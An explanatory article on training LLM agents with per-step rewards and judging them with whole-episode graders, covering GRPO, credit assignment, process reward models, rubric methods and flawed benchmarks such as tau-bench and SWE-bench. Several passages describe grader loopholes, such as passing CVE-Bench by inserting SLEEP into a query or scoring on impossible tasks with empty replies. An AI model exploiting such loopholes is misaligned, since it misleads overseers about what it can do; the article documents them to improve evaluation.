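# Per-step rewards and whole-episode graders for training and certifying LLM agents

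## What are a per-step reward and a trajectory-level grader?

An LLM agent is a large language model that acts in an environment over many steps, by calling tools or issuing commands, until it finishes a task or runs out of time. A per-step reward is a number that the agent receives after each action. A trajectory-level grader is a program, a model or a person that gives one score to the whole attempt. Developers often train an agent on per-step rewards and then judge the trained agent with a trajectory-level grader, so a good final score depends on how well the per-step rewards agree with the grader's score.

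Take a double-booked calendar. A manager has two meetings at 10:00 on Tuesday, a call with a board member and a team review, and the agent has to remove the clash and tell everyone it affects. One attempt might go as follows, with illustrative rewards:

| Step | Agent's action | Environment's response | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List Tuesday's meetings | Both 10:00 entries appear | 0.1 |
| 2 | Move the review to 14:00 | Error: the room is taken | −0.1 |
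| 3 | Move the review to 15:00 | Accepted, and the clash is gone | 0.5 |
| 4 | Email the new time to the attendees | Sent | 0.3 |
| 5 | Report that the work is complete | The attempt ends | 0 |

The rewards add up to 0.8. A trajectory-level grader for the same task could check only the end result: both meetings still exist, they no longer overlap, and every attendee has the new time. All three conditions hold, so the grader returns 1. Without the email in step 4, the rewards would still add up to 0.5, but the grader would return 0.

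A few terms recur throughout the subject. A step, or turn, is one action together with the environment's response. An episode is one attempt at a task from start to end, and its trajectory is the full record. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) writes the trajectory as a list of triples, (s_1, a_1, r_1) to (s_T, a_T, r_T), where s is the state, a the action and r the reward at each of T steps. The state covers everything that matters at that moment, such as the calendar, the mailbox and the conversation so far, and the agent may see only part of it. The return is the sum of the rewards:

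R = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T

Some developers discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^(t−1), where γ is a little below 1. Rewards are dense when most steps have a reward. An outcome reward is a single number given at the end of the episode, based on its result.

The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For a language model, it is a set of probabilities over what to write next, given the task and the history. Training changes those probabilities.

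Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an episode a "trial", uses "transcript" as another name for a trajectory, and defines the "outcome" as the final state of the environment. A grader can examine either the transcript or the outcome. In the guide's example, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a successful booking. The announcement is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

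### How training uses a reward

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, and the training program subtracts a baseline from the agent's score, or return, to get the advantage. The program then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. The baseline is necessary because a return of 0.8 is good on a task where the agent usually gets 0.3 but poor on one where it usually gets 0.95.

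Some methods train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the baseline at each point in an episode. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as "rapidly becoming the standard for agentic training". The agent makes a group of G attempts at the same task, and the group supplies its own baseline. The advantage of attempt i is

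A_i = (R_i − mean of R_1 … R_G) / (standard deviation of R_1 … R_G)

Suppose the agent tries the calendar task four times and the only reward is the grader's score at the end. The attempt in the table succeeds. Another attempt deletes the review, another moves it but never sends the email, and another runs out of steps. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433 (dividing by four inside the square root), so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If all four attempts had succeeded or all had failed, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the group would not change the policy.

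Versions of the formula differ a little. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, leaves out the division, which would make the advantages 0.75 and −0.25. This changes the size of the advantages but not their signs. *DeepSeekMath* also limits how far one update can move the policy and adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

### The credit assignment problem

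The formula produces one number per attempt, but an attempt contains many actions. With an outcome reward, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token of the attempt the same advantage. All five steps of the calendar agent's successful attempt therefore receive 1.73, including step 2, the failed request for an occupied room. In the attempt where the agent forgot the email, it correctly read the calendar and moved the review, but both steps receive −0.58.

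The credit assignment problem is working out which steps deserve praise or blame for an episode's result. A model can still learn when every step gets the same credit, because useful actions turn up more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. Over many groups, their average credit comes out higher, and the undeserved praise and blame tend to cancel. But uniform credit adds noise, which grows with the length of the episode. Zhang puts typical agent episodes at 10 to more than 100 turns, and notes that one wrong tool call at turn 3 gives dozens of correct later actions the same penalty. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) adds that routine turns, where there is little to decide, contribute variance to the update but no expected signal.

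In *ProAS*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the actions reinforced in successful episodes were "unreasonable". They used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Unreasonable actions made up 41.6% of the actions in successful ALFWorld episodes and 39.6% in successful WebShop episodes, and GRPO reinforced them too. These figures depend on the researchers' definition, which counted an action as reasonable if it matched a valid move in a graph built from earlier successful episodes. A sound but novel move could therefore count as unreasonable until it was added to the graph.

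Two smaller experiments in the same paper suggest that the misplaced credit matters. In the first, the researchers sampled 50 continuations from one ALFWorld situation, with and without four unreasonable actions in the agent's history. The household was in the same state both times, but the success rate was 82% without the bad actions and 58% with them. In the second, they took a failed episode, blocked the agent's original action at one of four points, and sampled 50 continuations from there. Blocking an early action, when the original episode had 47 unproductive steps left, led to success in 24% of the continuations, while blocking a late one, when it had four left, led to success in none. Each experiment used a single episode, so the percentages are weak evidence about agents in general, but they show that steps in one episode can affect its result very unequally.

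Per-step rewards are meant to supply detail that a single outcome reward lacks. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO in which a process reward model rates each step. The training program normalises these ratings across the group, then calculates each step's advantage by adding its normalised rating to those of all later steps. If three steps have normalised ratings of 1, −0.5 and 0.5, their advantages are 1, 0 and 0.5, whereas an outcome reward would give all three the same advantage.

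Collecting a reward at every step is not enough to bring this benefit. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* starts from a setup that adds the step rewards into a return and applies GRPO to it. The advantage is then again a single number for the whole attempt. The table's return of 0.8 would indicate that the attempt was fairly good but give no information about step 2. The developer has to choose both when to give rewards and how the training method distributes them across steps.

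### How often a score arrives and what it is for

Discussions of agents tend to treat "per-step" as another word for training and "whole-episode" as another word for testing. These are separate matters. A score can arrive after every step or once per episode, and a developer can use it to change the policy or only to judge it. All four combinations exist:

- **Every step, for training.** *Ghostexec*, a hackathon entry that simulates a busy executive's inbox and calendar, returns a dense reward after each action for a training method to use.
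- **Once per episode, for training.** In *Self-Credit* (2026), an agent's final answer earns a reward of 0 or 1, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token of the trajectory.
- **Every step, for judging.** In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a model reads a tool-using agent's trajectory and labels each action as correct, neutral or wrong. The neutral label is for reasonable exploration that makes little progress.
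- **Once per episode, for judging.** *ReliabilityBench* (2026) includes scheduling tasks in which agents book, move and cancel meetings, and a program checks the final state against the conditions for that task.

A scorer built for one use can also serve the other. OpenEnv's *Rubrics*, a tutorial for a framework described below, recommends using the same scoring code for training rewards and for evaluation, as "one source of truth". This keeps the two consistent, but it also means that training has already pushed the agent towards whatever the evaluation measures, including any mistakes in the scoring code.

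### The OpenEnv interface and the hackathon rules

OpenEnv is an open-source framework from Meta and Hugging Face that gives training environments a common interface. According to its *Concepts* page, the environment runs as a server and the agent connects to it as a client. The client calls `reset()` to start an episode and receives a first observation. It then calls `step(action)` repeatedly until the episode ends. After each call, the server carries out the action and returns a new observation, a numeric reward and a `done` flag that shows whether the episode has ended. The environment itself calculates the reward. Calling `state()` returns the environment's current state. OpenEnv's *Calendar Environment* puts a set of calendar tools behind these calls.

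Every response to `step` therefore has room for a reward, but a developer can leave it at zero until the last one. OpenEnv's `TrajectoryRubric` component supports this by storing the episode as it unfolds and computing a score only at the end. It can then turn that score into a list of per-step rewards, which the tutorial's example does by copying the final score to every step. The result looks like a dense reward but contains no more information than the outcome. A ready-made alternative shrinks the score for earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, success after five steps yields 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. This rule gives the largest share to the last step whatever that step did, but in the failed household episode that Ding and colleagues examined, the larger share would belong to earlier steps.

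Rewards can also be lost before they reach the trainer. In the tutorial's recipe for TRL, a library with a GRPO trainer, a wrapper stores the reward after each step and the trainer's reward function reads the stored value. If the wrapper overwrites that value at each step, it keeps only the latest reward, so a developer who wants the earlier ones to count has to add them up.

Meta introduced the framework to many developers in spring 2026 through a hackathon in India. According to PyTorch's *OpenEnv AI Hackathon* page, Meta hosted the event with Hugging Face and PyTorch from 25 March to 26 April. The first-round task was to build a small environment with "defined tasks, graders, and reward logic", according to the organisers' own page, Scaler's *India's Biggest MEGA AI Hackathon*.

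The detailed rules, which one entrant preserved as *Round 1 — Problem Statement*, required both kinds of score. The reward function had to give a signal over the full trajectory, "not just binary end-of-episode", crediting partial progress and penalising behaviour such as infinite loops and destructive actions. Each environment also needed at least three tasks, ranging from easy to hard, each with a programmatic grader that returned a score between 0 and 1 using deterministic criteria. Judges assessed the graders under "task and grader quality", worth 25% of the marks, and the reward under "environment design", worth 20%. The rules disqualified graders that always returned the same score, and stated that humans would check the top entries for exploits. They did not specify how the reward and the grader should relate, so an entrant could meet both requirements with scores that favoured different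 behaviour.

### What "certify" means

In this setting, "certify" covers claims of very different scope. The narrowest claims are about software. The hackathon's validation script printed "All 3/3 checks passed!" if an environment's server responded, its container built and it met the OpenEnv specification. The script did not require an agent to complete a task.

*Ghostexec* describes its two scores under the heading "teach the model, certify the run". The step reward is for training, while the graders turn whole trajectories into bounded scores on three scenarios, for what the entry calls "hackathon certification". Such a certificate covers one run on a known scenario.

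A certificate for an agent is a claim, backed by graded episodes, that the agent meets a stated standard on a stated set of tasks. The standard may be demanding, such as success in every one of several independent attempts. The certificate has to cover runs that nobody has seen yet, and in deployment people also rely on it for tasks and phrasings that were not in the set. The company Turing built Calendar Gym to test scheduling agents, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports that agents succeeded roughly 90% of the time when the tasks named calendars by their explicit identifiers, but roughly 40% of the time when the same tasks described them in ordinary language. A certificate based on the first set of tasks would be accurate for that set but would badly mislead an office whose staff write "the team calendar".

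## How is each step given a reward?

The rewards in the calendar example were illustrative. In a real training run, they have to come from a program, a model or a calculation over many attempts. Some rewards measure whether a step was correct, given what the agent knew at the time. Others estimate how much the step changed the chance of success. Still others are given for a behaviour the developer wants, such as telling the attendees about a new time, whether or not it affected the episode's result.

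The most direct way to measure a step's effect is to rerun it. A researcher restores the environment to the moment before the step, lets the agent continue many times from its original action and many times from an alternative, and compares the average results. Zhang shows that this gives an unbiased estimate if the restoration is exact and both branches continue under the same conditions. The estimate still depends on which alternative is chosen. Moving the review to 15:00 looks valuable compared with deleting it, but adds nothing compared with moving it to an equally good slot at 16:00.

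Reruns also take a lot of computation. With 16 continuations per step, a 50-step episode would need 800 for the original actions alone. Reruns may be impossible in live systems because, as *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out, an agent cannot take back an email or restore a deleted file. Most methods therefore use a substitute that needs less computation. Zhang treats these substitutes as proxies unless someone has calibrated them against real continuations or interventions.

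### Programmed checks

A programmed check compares the environment before and after an action and gives a fixed reward for each change on the developer's list. A calendar environment might give 0.5 when the last overlap disappears, 0.3 when the mail server records a message to every attendee, and −0.1 when a tool returns an error. The check uses almost no computing time and gives the same result every time, so most of the effort goes into writing and testing a list for each environment.

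The benefit depends heavily on the list of checks. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent on VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes boxes onto targets. The agent's success rate was 85.9% with an outcome reward alone and 87.5% with the puzzle's own step penalties added. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tried a cruder rule in the ALFWorld household simulation. A step scored 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. After 60 rounds of training, the agent succeeded in 11.4% of episodes, against 37.1% without the rule, because it had learned to take actions that had an effect but didn't help complete the task. Each figure comes from a single training run in a paper that proposes a rival method, so neither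 result is a fair test of carefully written checks.

### Labels from a language model

Many useful judgements, such as whether a search query was sensible or a question to the user was necessary, are hard to express as a change of state. A language model can make them by reading the task and the log of the episode. A trainer could convert AgentProcessBench's labels of correct, neutral and wrong into rewards of 1, 0 and −1. According to *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), AgentEvolver (2025) uses a language model to label individual actions good or bad after the episode.

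Such a label estimates whether a step is correct from the text alone. Sometimes the text doesn't contain enough information for even a capable judge to tell. Zhang proves this with a small construction, adapted here to a calendar agent. The agent sometimes books the large room and sometimes the small one, depending on something that the log omits, and every recorded attempt succeeds. The logs would look the same whether the large room or the small room were the safer choice in general, so a judge that sees only the logs cannot tell whether to reward or penalize booking the large room.

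Cost is the more common obstacle. Fan and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to find the earliest wrong step in tasks from four benchmarks. This cost $10.70 to $27.20 per 1,000 tasks, with a median delay of 7 to 10 seconds per task. One of their training runs contains 19,200 episodes, so judging all of them at those prices would cost roughly $200 to $520, and more if the judge had to assess every step. They trained their agents with a cheaper kind of judge instead.

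### A decision model as the judge

A decision model answers yes/no questions with probabilities and writes no text. Fan and colleagues used Jev 1.13, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe AI, without giving it any step labels or adjusting it for the task. After each episode they send it the task, the log and one question per step, which asks whether that step brought the task closer to completion, given what came before it. For step k the model returns a probability p_k, which they convert into a step credit:

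c_k = (p_k − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities for all steps in the group of attempts at that task. The floor of 0.1 prevents tiny differences from producing large credits. The trainer then adds w × c_k to the step's ordinary GRPO advantage, where w is a fixed weight. If a group had a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a step with a probability of 0.48 would get a credit of 1.65 and one with 0.06 would get −0.45.

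Steps receive this credit even when every attempt at a task fails. In the first round of training, every attempt failed on 9 of the 16 tasks in ALFWorld and 14 of the 16 in WebShop, the simulated online shop. An outcome reward gives GRPO no information about these tasks, but the decision model can still distinguish an attempt that found the right object from one that stood still.

The full text of the question is closer to a list of desired behaviours than to a request to estimate the chance of success. For ALFWorld, it tells the model to answer "true" if the agent goes to an unsearched place that could hold a needed object, picks up such an object, brings it to the right place or uses the right appliance on it, and "false" if the agent returns to a searched place without a reason. In a check before training, the average score was 0.92 for taking an object that the task named and 0.07 for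 taking any other object. First visits averaged 0.44 and return visits 0.17. In effect, the developer writes the checks in English and the model decides whether each step satisfies them.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the credit raised average success in ALFWorld from 66.3% to 90.0% in rooms seen in training, and from 63.7% to 92.9% in new rooms. These are means over three training runs per method. Scoring cost less than $20 per run and took about ten seconds per round. Training also finished sooner than with plain GRPO, because the agent learned to complete episodes in fewer steps.

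The method needed more adjustment on WebShop. An untrained agent mostly buys the wrong product, so purchases scored 0.08 on average and searches 0.46. In a pilot run, this credit led the agent to buy less often, with purchases falling from 39 to 23 of 128 episodes in three rounds. Fan and colleagues therefore compared purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches, reduced w from 1 to 0.3, and chose the question from four candidate wordings. Success then rose from 59.1% to 72.2%. Most of the shopping goals in that test also occur in training. On goals the agent had never trained on, success rose from 69.2% to 77.0%, with one run per method.

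The decision model's input also includes the episode's outcome, in the last line of the log, so its scores could have just repeated that outcome. In the first 25 rounds of one ALFWorld run, the outcome explained 7% of the variation in the scores, while the kind of step explained 39%. The large gain therefore seems to come from distinguishing between steps. It is less clear how much of the gain would carry over to larger agents, or to environments for which nobody has tuned the question.

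### Trained process reward models

Developers first used process reward models for mathematics, where a line of working is usually right or wrong. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent's actions are rarely so clearly right or wrong. A web agent that clicks the wrong button can go back at once. An agent that has to post a comment may first need to leave the page and log in, even though this takes it further from the comment box. They therefore train a model to predict whether the agent will succeed instead of whether each action is correct.

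The model's main output is what they call the promise of an action. In the notation of reinforcement learning this is Q(s_t, a_t), the expected final result if the agent takes action a_t in state s_t and then continues with its current policy. When the result is 0 or 1, promise is simply the probability of success. Progress is the improvement that the action brings:

A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)

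V(s_t) is the expected result just before the agent chooses an action. Xi and colleagues assume that the environment is deterministic and that only the final step earns a reward. Under those assumptions, V(s_t) equals the promise of the previous action, so a step's progress is its promise minus the previous step's promise. If logging in raises the chance of a successful comment from 0.4 to 0.7, its promise is 0.7 and its progress is 0.3. Training penalises the squared error in each step's promise and the squared error in its progress.

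The model's training examples usually come from running the agent forward from each step. Xi and colleagues tested a version that runs 16 continuations and labels the action 1 if any of them succeeds. This label reflects whether success is still possible more than how likely it is. An action that leaves a 10% chance of success would get a 1 about 81% of the time, since the probability that all 16 continuations fail is 0.9^16, or about 0.19.

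AgentPRM avoids these extra continuations by using temporal-difference learning, which relies on complete episodes and the model's own predictions. The label for the last step is the actual result. The label for an earlier step is the model's current estimate for the step before it plus the changes that follow, with less weight on more distant ones. The continuation method used 1.9 times as many tokens as AgentPRM in WebShop and 2.8 times as many in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and its models performed slightly worse.

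Xi and colleagues report their main gains for search, where the reward model helps an agent choose among candidate actions while it works. With a 3-billion-parameter model in WebShop, a search guided by AgentPRM succeeded in 76.0% of tasks. The same search guided by a model trained to predict only the outcome reached 57.0%, and an agent fine-tuned on its own successful episodes reached 48.0% without any search. AgentPRM's scores therefore rank actions well, but the paper's reinforcement-learning test does not show whether they make good per-step training rewards. In that test, learning was steadier with AgentPRM than with the other reward models, but the agent received only the final step's score, as a single reward for the whole trajectory.

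### Signals derived from outcomes

A developer can also assign credit to each step using the outcomes of ordinary training attempts, without a judge or separate labels. Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO; Feng et al., 2025) finds states that are exactly the same across several attempts at a task and compares what happened after each attempt's next action.

Suppose an agent makes three attempts at a calendar task, and each reaches a step where the room turns out to be taken at 14:00. In the first attempt, the agent moves the review to 15:00 and succeeds after two more steps. In the second, it requests 14:00 again and succeeds after four more. In the third, it deletes the review and fails. With a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted rewards are 0.95² = 0.90, 0.95⁴ = 0.81 and 0. Their mean is 0.57, so the step advantages are 0.33, 0.24 and −0.57 before any division by the standard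 deviation. GiGPO adds this step advantage to the usual whole-episode advantage.

The comparison estimates how much better an action turned out than the other actions tried from the same state. It needs no extra model or extra attempts. But if no state recurs, there is nothing to compare, and if every attempt fails, the step advantages are zero. States often repeat exactly in a small household simulation but rarely in an open conversation, where one differently worded email creates a new state.

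Two groups with competing methods have reproduced GiGPO. Fan and colleagues found that using it instead of GRPO raised the success rate from 66.3% to 86.3% in familiar ALFWorld rooms and from 59.1% to 66.1% in WebShop. Liu and colleagues used a larger model and found smaller gains, from 80.1% to 84.1% in WebShop and from 85.6% to 85.9% in VisualSokoban.

Liu and colleagues' own method, iStar, does not need repeated states. It trains a second language model alongside the agent, using pairs of attempts in which one had a better outcome than the other. The training method, a form of Direct Preference Optimization, makes the actions of the better attempt more probable under the second model, relative to the agent's previous policy, and those of the worse attempt less probable. The reward for an action is then

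r_t = β log [π_φ(a_t | history) / π_old(a_t | history)]

where π_φ is the second model, π_old is the agent's previous policy and β is a scaling constant. An action that the second model considers twice as probable gets 0.69β, and one that it considers half as probable gets −0.69β. The reward estimates how characteristic an action is of better attempts. When the program checks a pair, it adds up the rewards in each attempt and compares the two totals. No individual step has a correct answer, so the division of credit depends on what the second model has picked up from many pairs.

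The trainer standardises these rewards across all steps in the group and adds them to the episode advantage. The second model requires extra memory and computing time. Liu and colleagues added iStar to RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others. The success rate rose from 77.4% to 86.5% in WebShop and from 86.3% to 91.7% in VisualSokoban, averaged over three runs.

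The method also works where no program can check the result. In SOTOPIA, a simulation of social situations, a language model gives each participant a score from 0 to 10 for how well it achieved its goal. With iStar, the agent's score in hard scenarios rose from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to a copy of itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%, not the 14% and 48% that Liu and colleagues report.

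Oh and colleagues use almost the same formula for a different purpose. Their "progress advantage" compares an agent that has already gone through reinforcement learning with the reference model from which that training began:

A*(s, a) = β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

The derivation starts from a common training objective, which rewards the agent for good results and penalizes it, with weight β, for drifting away from the reference model. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each action by exp(A*/β), where A* is the action's advantage. Taking logarithms gives the formula, which implies that if training made an action much more probable, that action must have had a high advantage. Unlike AgentPRM's simplified formula for progress, this result also holds when the environment responds unpredictably.

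The signal takes little extra compute, because it needs only the two models' probabilities for text that the agent has already written. But the proof applies to a perfectly trained policy and its true reference model. The signal also recovers the advantage for the reward the original developer used, which outsiders rarely know and which may have little to do with the present task. In a controlled test on Sokoban, Oh and colleagues used the signal to pick one of 128 attempts for each of 64 puzzles. With the true reference model, they picked a successful attempt every time. When they used a related base model instead, they beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points.

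The experiments used progress advantage only to evaluate finished attempts, never as a training reward. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight attempts raised Qwen3.5-9B's average success rate across four benchmarks from 54.7% to 62.1%. This result is encouraging for selection, but it does not show what would happen if an agent were trained to increase the score.

### Rubrics that cite steps

DRACO, by Gandhi and colleagues, first judges the whole episode and then identifies the steps responsible. For each task, a language model writes a list of criteria based on the instruction and what happened in the group of attempts. The judge marks each criterion as passed, failed or not applicable for each attempt, and cites the steps that justify its verdict. The program drops any criterion that no attempt failed. If an attempt passes p of the remaining criteria and fails f, its reward is (p − f) /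 (p + f). GRPO turns these rewards into one advantage A per attempt.

To divide A among the steps, the program calculates the quality Q_j of each step: the share of the criteria citing step j that passed. (This Q is unrelated to AgentPRM's.) A step without citations gets the average quality of the cited steps. The weight w_j is Q_j when A is positive or zero, and 1 − Q_j when A is negative. In an above-average attempt, most of the praise therefore goes to the good steps. In a below-average one, most of the blame goes to the bad steps. The advantage for each token in step j is

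a_j = A × N w_j / (n_j × Σ w_k)

where n_j is the number of tokens in the step, N is the total over all steps, and the sum runs over the steps of the attempt. This keeps the total equal to what GRPO would have assigned to the same tokens. It also stops a step from gaining influence by being long, and it can never turn praise into blame or blame into praise.

The quality score measures whether a step showed the behaviours that the criteria describe. The judge is not given the task's outcome. In one real example, an attempt passed two criteria and failed three, which gave it a reward of −0.2. The other attempts in its group had a lower average reward, so its advantage was positive, and its two best steps each received three times the total credit of its two worst.

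Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps in which a program checks the final result. On the standard test set, DRACO completed 85.3% of the tasks, compared with 69.4% before training and 80.0% after ordinary GRPO with the true outcome as its reward. Part of the lead over GRPO comes from the rubrics themselves, since the agent reached 82.1% with the same rubrics but equal credit for every step. Citing steps added the remaining 3.2 points. With a single fixed rubric for all tasks, citing steps added only 0.8 points. The trained agent passed nearly every criterion in the fixed rubric, and when all verdicts agree, there is no basis for favouring one step over another.

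Judging 100 rounds of training with GPT-5.4 cost $1,607. When the agent judged its own attempts, the cost fell to $316 and the success rate fell to 81.1%, still slightly higher than with training on true outcomes. Gandhi and colleagues did not repeat the training runs, so differences of a percentage point or two may be noise. They also acknowledge that better final results do not prove that the credit went to the right steps.

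### One attempt, four sets of rewards

The successful calendar attempt shows how far these methods can disagree. Suppose a rubric contains the following criteria, and at least one attempt in the group failed each of them:

| Criterion | Verdict | Steps cited |
|---|---|---|
| Finds both clashing meetings before changing either | Pass | 1 |
| Checks that a room is free before requesting it | Fail | 2, 3 |
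| Removes the clash and keeps both meetings | Pass | 3 |
| Tells every attendee the new time | Pass | 4 |
| Gives the manager the new time in the final report | Fail | 5 |

The step qualities are 1, 0, 0.5, 1 and 0, which add up to 2.5. If the attempt has an advantage of 1 and its steps are equally long, each step's advantage is 5 × w_j / 2.5, or twice its quality. For AgentPRM, suppose the chance of success before the first step is 0.25, in line with the one success in four attempts in the earlier example. The remaining values are also illustrative:

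| Step | Programmed check | Judge's label | Promise | Progress | DRACO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List Tuesday's meetings | 0.1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 2. Request 14:00, but the room is taken | −0.1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 3. Move the review to 15:00 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 4. Email the attendees | 0.3 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 2 |
| 5. Report that the work is complete | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0 |

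The columns have different scales, and a trainer would normally standardise all but the last, so it is more useful to compare how each method ranks the steps. Listing the meetings is correct and satisfies a criterion, so the judge gives it full marks and DRACO gives it one of the two highest advantages. Its progress is almost zero because nearly every attempt begins this way, so the step barely changes the chance of success.

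The methods' scores differ most for the failed request for 14:00. The programmed check penalises it for returning an error message. The judge considers it reasonable exploration and rates it neutral. AgentPRM gives it a small positive score because the agent has ruled out one slot and is now slightly more likely to find a free one. DRACO gives it no credit because the only criterion that cites it failed. The email scores well under every method because it satisfies a criterion and many attempts fail by omitting it.

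The rankings can also change as the agent improves. The progress scores add up to 0.75, the difference between the final result of 1 and the initial 0.25 chance of success. Once the agent succeeds 95% of the time, the progress scores in a successful attempt add up to only 0.05, and remembering the email gets almost no reward. The programmed check would still give it 0.3.

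## How is a whole episode graded, and what does the grade miss?

A trajectory-level grader is simpler than most per-step methods because it does not have to divide credit among steps. It still has to reduce a long record to one number, and that number depends on which parts of the record it checks. Some graders check only the end state, meaning the calendar, database or files the agent leaves behind. Others also check the actions, tool responses and messages that led there. If the calendar agent had opened the board member's private diary without permission before moving the review, an end-state grader would still have returned 1.

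### Comparing the final state with an answer key

The best-known end-state grader belongs to τ-bench, a benchmark that the company Sierra launched in June 2024. A language model plays the customer of an airline or an online shop, and the agent has to help the customer without breaking a written policy. The agent can look up and change records by calling tools. For each task, the developers wrote a correct sequence of tool calls, and the resulting database is the target. When the conversation ends, a program compares the agent's database with the target. If the customer asked for information, the program also searches the agent's messages for the required text.

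The agent's intermediate steps don't affect this comparison. A calendar agent that first requests 14:00 and gets an error ends with the same records as one that requests 15:00 immediately, so both pass. But an agent that picks 16:00 fails, even if that slot is just as good. The grader in the original calendar example avoids this problem by checking a short list of conditions instead of a single target. Any good slot can then pass, but the grader misses problems the developer's list doesn't cover, such as the agent deleting a dentist's appointment to make room.

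To guard against both errors, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that the answer key should include every state a successful attempt could reach, and that the comparison should cover records that ought to stay the same as well as those that ought to change. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a set of 224 tasks in workplace software, grades the list of changes between the start and end of the episode, which makes unwanted changes easier to catch.

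Zhu and colleagues also recommend a target that is hard to reach by accident, which many τ-bench tasks lack. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so their correct final state is an unchanged database. These make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that returned only empty replies therefore scored 38% on the airline set, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. The database was correct in each of those passes, but a grader would have to read the conversation to tell whether the agent had refused the request or ignored it.

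Seven of the ten popular benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed had graders whose verdicts did not reliably match success. They found a similar fault in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security holes in web applications. Its grader treated the command SLEEP in a database log as proof of one kind of attack, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query. This inflated the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points. Grading errors can also lower scores. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, websites changed after the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section and made one agent's score there 28 points too low.

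The answer key can also be wrong. *SABER* (2025) describes airline tasks with contradictory booking policies, and retail tasks in which the customer asks to pay "with the credit card" when several cards are on file. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page from a public leaderboard of agents, reports known faults in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks. According to its notes on the remaining 26, the answer key for some of the faulty tasks includes cancellations that the policy forbids, so an agent that followed the policy would fail.

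Scores on the original airline tasks are now mainly of historical interest. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* presents the current version, dated to March 2026 by systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*. This version corrects many of the old answer keys and adds a set of banking tasks, where the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. The grading method has changed less. Success in the banking tasks still depends on database updates, and *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) grades by the final state alone because researchers usually report τ-bench results that way.

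### Running hidden tests

A single target state is of little use for grading most programming tasks, because many different code changes can fix the same fault. SWE-bench, released in 2023, runs tests instead. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure. Each problem comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. The grader applies the agent's change, called a patch, and runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass on the new code. The second passes on the old code and should still pass, which checks that the patch hasn't broken something else. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

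The tests usually come from the project's own fix and can depend on its details. In one problem, the original developer wrote a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. The name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses a different one fails.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such cases. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Epoch AI estimated that only 5% to 10% of the 500 had flaws. OpenAI later audited 138 of them that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4%. Tests required unstated details in 35.5% of the audited problems and checked for features outside the issue in another 18.8%. The 138 were hard cases, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the set would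 be faulty.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but it has since withdrawn that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working with a human reviewer found 27.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks to be broken, while a separate panel of engineers found 34.1% broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable as written.

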